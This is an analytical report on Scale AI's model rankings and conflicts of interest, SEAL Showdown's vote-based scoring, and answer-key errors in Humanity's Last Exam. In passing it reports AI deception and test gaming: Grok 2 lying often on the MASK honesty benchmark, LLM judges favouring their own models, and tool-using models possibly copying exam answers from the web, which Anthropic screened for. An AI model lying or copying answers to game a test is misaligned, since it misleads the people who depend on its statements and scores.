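Bansal and Maini calculate a judge's self-bias by taking the votes it gave its own model, subtracting the votes the other judge gave that model, and dividing by the model's total votes from both judges. For GPT-4o this is (407 − 314) / (407 + 314), or 12.9%. For Claude it is (489 − 396) / (489 + 396), or 10.5%. The numerator must be the same in both cases, here 93, because each judge cast 803 votes and every extra vote for one model is one fewer for the other. The percentages differ only because the models received different vote totals, though Bansal and Maini read the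 difference as a possible sign that the judges work differently.

That measurement can't show which judge was biased. If the two models were equally good, Claude favoured its own model, but if model B was better, Claude may have been right and GPT-4o may have overrated model A.

The simulation probably also exaggerates the effect. One language model wrote all of a company's training answers and then graded the result, whereas a real company uses thousands of people with different tastes, and a real lab buys from several suppliers. Bansal and Maini also do not show that the people who graded for the leaderboards had written training data. Graders' tastes matter little in subjects with a single correct answer, such as arithmetic.

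Still, a small bias could matter. Changing the judge moved each model by 44 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. First and third place in Scale's first coding ranking were 43 points apart. A better experiment would have Scale's graders and another firm's score the same answers, and check whether each group favours the models its own firm helped to train.

### Safeguards and the promised review

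Most of Scale's safeguards dealt with cheating by developers. Secret questions and the entry rule made it harder for a lab to train on the test. Scale used interviews and trial tasks to check that graders knew the subject, but a knowledgeable grader can still prefer a familiar style. Scale also published its methods, so outsiders could criticise the design but not check the grades.

Outside review was the safeguard that would have addressed the conflict of interest. Scale said in its launch announcement that it planned to work with "trusted third party organizations" to review the leaderboards. Truong and colleagues, writing in 2025 or later, still list external review as "planned", so it had apparently not taken place by then. Scale's reports on its later rankings in September 2025 don't mention a review either.

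Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions secret while publishing what a test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They rate Scale "moderate" for trust. They cite the US government's test of face recognition software as one model of good practice. It also uses secret data, but it comes from an agency with no commercial stake in the results.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, was one of the outsiders who endorsed the leaderboards at launch. That November he became an adviser to Scale, while already advising Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Scale paid him $12 a year and xAI paid him $1, with no equity in either company, according to Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*.

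A payment of $12 a year is too small to sway anyone's judgement. The close ties matter more, because CAIS was Scale's partner on WMDP, MASK and Humanity's Last Exam, and Hendrycks was advising xAI, whose models those benchmarks would test. An endorsement from such a close collaborator can't replace an independent review. However, there is no sign that xAI benefited. On MASK, its Grok 2 lied more often than any other model whose scores the paper lists.

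### Meta buys 49%

Bansal and Maini had worried about Scale's customers, and seven months later one of those customers, Meta, bought a stake in the company. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that Meta had paid about $15 billion for 49% of Scale in non-voting shares (other reports put the price at $14.3 billion). Alexandr Wang left to work on "superintelligence" at Meta, and Jason Droege became interim chief executive of Scale.

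Meta's stake in Scale carried no votes. But Meta would gain if Scale did well, it planned to buy more data from Scale, and Wang, now a Meta employee, stayed on Scale's board. *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Scale intended to keep operating as an independent business. Droege promised customers that Scale remained committed to them. These assurances concerned the company as a whole and included no new rule for the rankings.

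Google, Scale's largest customer, was reportedly planning to leave, and Microsoft and xAI were also looking to pull back. OpenAI's finance chief at first said the company would keep working with Scale, but within days a spokesperson confirmed that it was phasing the work out (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). The spokesperson said the phase-out had begun before Meta's investment, because OpenAI needed more specialised data than Scale could supply, and that Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs. The Meta deal therefore can't explain all of the loss. By September, Scale had lost notable customers and announced job cuts, according to OODA Loop's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*.

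These reports all concern training data, and none mentions a lab cancelling a contract for testing or red-teaming. The departures are therefore not evidence that any lab did so, though one might well have, since private testing can give the tester access to an unreleased model and few companies would want a supplier part-owned by a rival to have that access.

Public rankings don't depend on such contracts, because Scale can pay to use a released model like anyone else. The rankings continued after the deal, and in December Liu (2025) counted 15 new benchmarks for the year in *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards*. Losing customers weakened the original objection, because Scale had fewer of them to please. But Scale was now ranking its largest shareholder's models against those of the shareholder's competitors.

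### SEAL Showdown

In September 2025 Scale added SEAL Showdown, a ranking based on users' votes in an app that gives Scale's contributors free access to leading models. The app occasionally shows a user two replies to the same message, one from the model they are already using and one from another, without naming either model. The user picks one, or marks both as good or both as bad. Voting is optional and unpaid, a Scale product manager told Bloomberg (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025).

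Scale turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests. Each model gets a strength β, and the probability that model 1 beats model 2 is

P = σ(β₁ − β₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Equally strong models each win half the time, and the stronger model's chance of winning rises as the gap grows. But users also like long replies. A reply 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Scale therefore adds terms to the formula for differences in length, formatting and loading time, so that β excludes their effects.

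At launch, OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat led with 1,113 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 with 1,094. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tied for last place among 13 entries. Its score was 1,000 because Scale had chosen it as the reference point for the scores, a choice that does not affect the order. The corrections for style moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Llama up by one. Such corrections are common in these rankings, and the result is unfavorable to Meta, but they show how much the order can depend on the evaluator's decisions.

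Showdown ranks only publicly available models, and Scale must give 30 days' notice before removing one. These rules would prevent a practice that Truong and colleagues recount from Chatbot Arena, a rival ranking, where Meta reportedly tried out 27 versions of Llama 4 and published only the best.

The rule on data sales is weaker. Scale promises never to hand over the votes behind the rankings, and to wait 60 days before selling data from a similar source. Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, says this stops developers from simply tuning their models to the ranking. But people's tastes change little in two months, so a developer could buy the older data and learn what the voters like. The voters also come from Outlier, Scale's platform for recruiting people to produce training data. This is close to the overlap that Bansal and Maini warned about, although here the votes come from many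 people, most of whom vote only a few times.

Neither the technical report nor Gu's announcement, which calls Showdown "trustworthy by design", mentions that Meta owns 49% of Scale. In the report, Scale promises to keep the votes from "outside parties" but does not say whether Meta is one. In November 2025 Scale published an analysis of why OpenAI's GPT-5 (not GPT-5 Chat) had done surprisingly badly on Showdown. Scale acknowledged that OpenAI had designed that version more for coding and other work through its developer service than for chat. The explanation is reasonable, but a competitor of Meta did badly in the ranking, so Showdown's own documents should disclose that Meta owns almost half of Scale.

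## Humanity's Last Exam: how it was built and how reliable its answers are

SEAL Showdown ranks models by what users like, whereas Humanity's Last Exam, which CAIS and Scale released in January 2025, consists of questions that should each have one right answer. Taste hardly affects the exam's scores, but they are only as reliable as its answer key.

CAIS and Scale wanted a harder test because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, leaving little room to tell them apart. The new exam has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects. Mathematics accounts for 41% of them, biology and medicine for 11% and chemistry for 7%. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another shows an inscription from a Roman tombstone and asks for a translation of the Palmyrene script. About a quarter of the questions are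 multiple-choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer.

The preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) described the exam as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The version *Nature* published a year later has "expert-level" in place of "final".

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (CAIS, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed.

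A contributor wrote a question, an answer and a detailed solution. The platform then tried the question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If the question had no image, the platform also tried it on o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. If six models guessed at random among five options, this allowance would raise the question's chance of passing from 26% to 66%.

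When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to revise the question, for example by changing the number of answer options. The platform logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models.

These questions went to human reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields. In the first round, one to three reviewers gave feedback on each question and helped the contributor improve it, which produced about 6,000 candidates. In the second round, organisers and reviewers chose the final questions from those rated good or outstanding. They published 2,500 and kept others as a private test set.

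Neither round required reviewers to verify the solutions in full. Many questions were so specialised that the organisers asked reviewers only to judge whether each one fitted the guidelines. After release, the organisers offered rewards for reporting errors and removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search. They also accepted thousands of late submissions, which gave them a second private set.

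OpenAI's o3-mini grades each answer by comparing it with the answer key. It accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction for a decimal, but it is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This rule is sensible because a weak grader could otherwise overrule a strong model, but it also means that a model gets no credit for a correct answer when the key is wrong.

### Why the first scores were so low

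| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | 8.5% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (released after the exam) | 25.3% | 50% |

The organisers had used the first four models in the table to filter the questions. GPT-4o had already failed nearly every question that was accepted, so a score near zero was guaranteed. It scored above zero mainly because models can answer differently on a second try, and because some multiple-choice questions were accepted even though one model had answered them correctly. CAIS and Scale acknowledge that the scores are low partly by design and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

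The questions were also hard for models of the time that were not used to filter them. DeepSeek R1 scored 8.5%, and Claude 4 Sonnet, released months after the exam, scored 7.8%. These models may, however, have shared weaknesses with the ones used for filtering.

Every model used in the filter came from a company that bought data from Scale, so the filter, if anything, put Scale's customers at a disadvantage. The authors still should have disclosed Scale's data sales and the advisory roles of Hendrycks, a senior author, in *Nature*, where they declared no competing interests.

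Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual success rate. Each model must state its confidence in each answer, from 0% to 100%. If a model is well calibrated, about half of the answers it gives with 50% confidence are right. A model that reported 92% confidence every time and got 3% right would have a calibration error of 89%. When a model's confidence varies, the error is the square root of the average squared gap across confidence levels, which gives large gaps more weight. GPT-4o's error of 89% therefore means that it usually reported high confidence in its wrong answers. For a user, this may be a more serious fault than failing to answer specialist questions.

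CAIS and Scale also compared accuracy with the length of models' answers, including their reasoning. Accuracy rose with length up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell, and they concluded that a larger reasoning budget is not always better. But the fall does not show that extra reasoning made the answers worse, because they grouped answers by how much the models happened to write, and models probably write most on the questions they find hardest.

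### Scores in 2026

Before release, the exam's creators thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025. Progress was slightly slower than that. In February 2026 the record was 48.4%, held by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Scores still rose very fast, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a single year.

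Later scores depend on whether the model could use tools. When Claude Mythos Preview was tested with tools, it could search the web, read pages and run code, according to an online summary titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Because the exam's questions are public, a model with web access might find the answers online. Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam, had another model check the transcripts for signs of copying, and marked confirmed cases as wrong.

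| Model | Who ran the test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 57.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 60.9% | 65.0% |

The Fable scores come from Anthropic's own launch table, as reproduced by Vellum, an AI software company. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran its own tests, in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 61.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 59.1%. According to its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, the firm uses only the 2,158 text-only questions and takes one answer to each. The leaderboard does not mention tools, and its score for Fable 5.1 is close to Anthropic's figure without them.

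The record may have risen since then. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that it set new highs on various benchmarks.

### How the filter collects wrong answers

The filter was meant to keep hard questions, but it also kept questions whose answer keys were wrong. A model's correct answer to such a question doesn't match the key, so the platform marks it wrong.

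Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 (5%) have wrong answer keys that no model matches. All 50 pass the filter. The models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, which removes 760 and leaves 190. Wrong keys now make up 50 of the remaining 240 questions, or about 21%, roughly four times the original share, because the filter removed only sound questions.

In general, if a share e of the submissions have wrong keys and the models solve a share s of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys among the survivors is

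e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s)).

The problem gets worse as models improve. If models solved 95% of the sound questions in this example, more than half of the remaining questions would have wrong answer keys. The same applies to ambiguous questions, because a model may choose a reasonable reading that the author did not intend.

The real filter passed about 13,000 questions out of 70,000 attempts, or 19%. If every question with a wrong answer key passed, an initial error rate of under 3% would be enough to produce a 15% error rate among the questions that passed. This is a rough guide, since some attempts were probably revisions of earlier ones and human reviewers later removed most of the questions that passed. But those reviewers did not have to verify the solutions in full, and the prizes rewarded contributors for questions that models got wrong. A contributor who had made an honest mistake would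 have seen every model fail and taken that as a sign of a good question.

### What the audits found

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, estimated that 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. These two subjects make up less than a fifth of the exam.

CAIS and Scale had audited the questions themselves before release. They hired students from leading US universities to solve 200 questions in full, identified common faults, and removed or revised similar questions. They then repeated this with 200 new questions. Whenever a student flagged an error, the student, the organisers and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. The final estimate of expert disagreement was 15.4%. With a sample of this size, chance alone could move the figure by about five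 percentage points either way.

After FutureHouse's report, the organisers reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%. Counting every question with at least one dissenting reviewer raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately, several AI models each tried the question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed unchanged. For faulty questions in mathematics and four scientific fields, two teams independently proposed repairs, and experts chose between them or combined them. The researchers revised 1,143 questions this way and left the other 689 as uncertain.

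| Audit | Questions | What counted against a question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Conflict with published research | 29 ± 3.7% |
| CAIS and Scale | Sample from all subjects | Disagreement, after discussion with the author | 15.4% |
| CAIS and Scale | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement, after several reviews | About 18% |
| CAIS and Scale | Biology, chemistry and health | One dissenting reviewer | 25% |
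| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | A fault in any part, or unresolved doubt | 46% revised, 28% uncertain |

The last row does not show that three-quarters of the answers are bad. Many of the revisions corrected only the worked solution, which does not affect scores. "Uncertain" often meant that the team lacked the expertise or evidence to decide. The team made no repairs in engineering or the humanities.

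The effect on scores gives a better idea of how many errors mattered. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the text-only questions rose from 33.4% to 43.3% after the repairs, a gain of about 10 points. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, it rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 points. If the overall gain came only from those questions, they must make up about 26% of the test (10 divided by 38). The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models that Zhai and colleagues list, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

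Probably fewer than a quarter of the answer keys were wrong, since some changes only corrected a question's notation or wording. The team also used AI models to suggest repairs, which may have moved some of the new answers towards those that models tend to give. The team belongs to Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and so has an interest in the exam. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, however, as Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, less than GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek's model.

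The repairs also separated two models that had tied but otherwise left the order of the seven models unchanged, with Gemini 3 Pro first and Grok 4.1 last. Wrong answer keys lowered all the models' scores by roughly similar amounts, so they distort the scores much more than the ranking.

### The reply to FutureHouse

CAIS and Scale made three points in reply to FutureHouse. The first is that a question needs several reviewers, because a single reviewer may miss a decades-old paper or basic concept that settles the answer. In their own figures, disagreement fell from 25% to 18% when they took more than one dissenter into account, which supports this point and explains part of the gap with FutureHouse. But 18% is still a high error rate for an exam.

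They also said that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily check in the literature. This may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise that every solution is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If only the contributor has seen the evidence, no one else can tell whether the question is hard or the answer is wrong.

Finally, they said that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers had looked for an answer that would be right without any options. That is a fair objection to some of the reviews, but it doesn't apply to exact-answer questions, which make up three-quarters of the exam.

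One of the repairs by Zhai and colleagues shows how hard it can be to decide which answer is right. The question concerned speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a "draft" model propose tokens for a "target" model to accept or reject. Answerers had to say how often the target would accept a proposal if both models were identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips run the two steps differently and produce slightly different numbers. The repaired answer is exactly 100%, because in theory two identical models give every token the same probability. An engineer with practical experience might well prefer the original answer. The real fault is that the question did not specify whether it was about the theory or the hardware.

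### The highest meaningful score

If 15.4% of the exam's answer keys are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 84.6%. To score much higher, it would have to match the wrong keys, either by luck or because it had seen them in its training data. A score of 95% would therefore suggest contamination more than knowledge.

The limit is approximate. Sampling error alone puts it between about 80% and 90%, and some of the disputed answer keys are probably right, which would raise it. *HLE-Verified* implies a larger share of faulty questions, which would lower it, but not as far as 74%, because models got some of those questions right even before the repairs. If the limit is 84.6%, Claude Opus 5.5's score of 61.4% would mean that it answered about 73% of the sound questions correctly.

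Live Science reported that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, which is hard to reconcile with the audits. Even experts who knew their subjects perfectly would lose marks wherever the answer key was wrong, and the organisers themselves put disagreement at about 18% in biology and chemistry.

CAIS and Scale promised a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, that would correct errors and add new questions. They wanted researchers to be able to switch to it once models neared the highest score that errors in the original allowed. They have since launched it, according to the encyclopaedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. But in August 2026 Artificial Analysis was still using the May 2025 version of the original, so any errors left in that version affected the scores it published.

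Even if every answer in the key were correct, a high score would show only that a model can answer expert questions that have definite answers. CAIS and Scale say a high score alone would not show that a model could do research independently or had reached artificial general intelligence, because researchers also have to decide which questions to ask and often have no key to check against. Evidence of research ability has to come from research itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these sister models solved two open problems in black hole physics in tests before their release.
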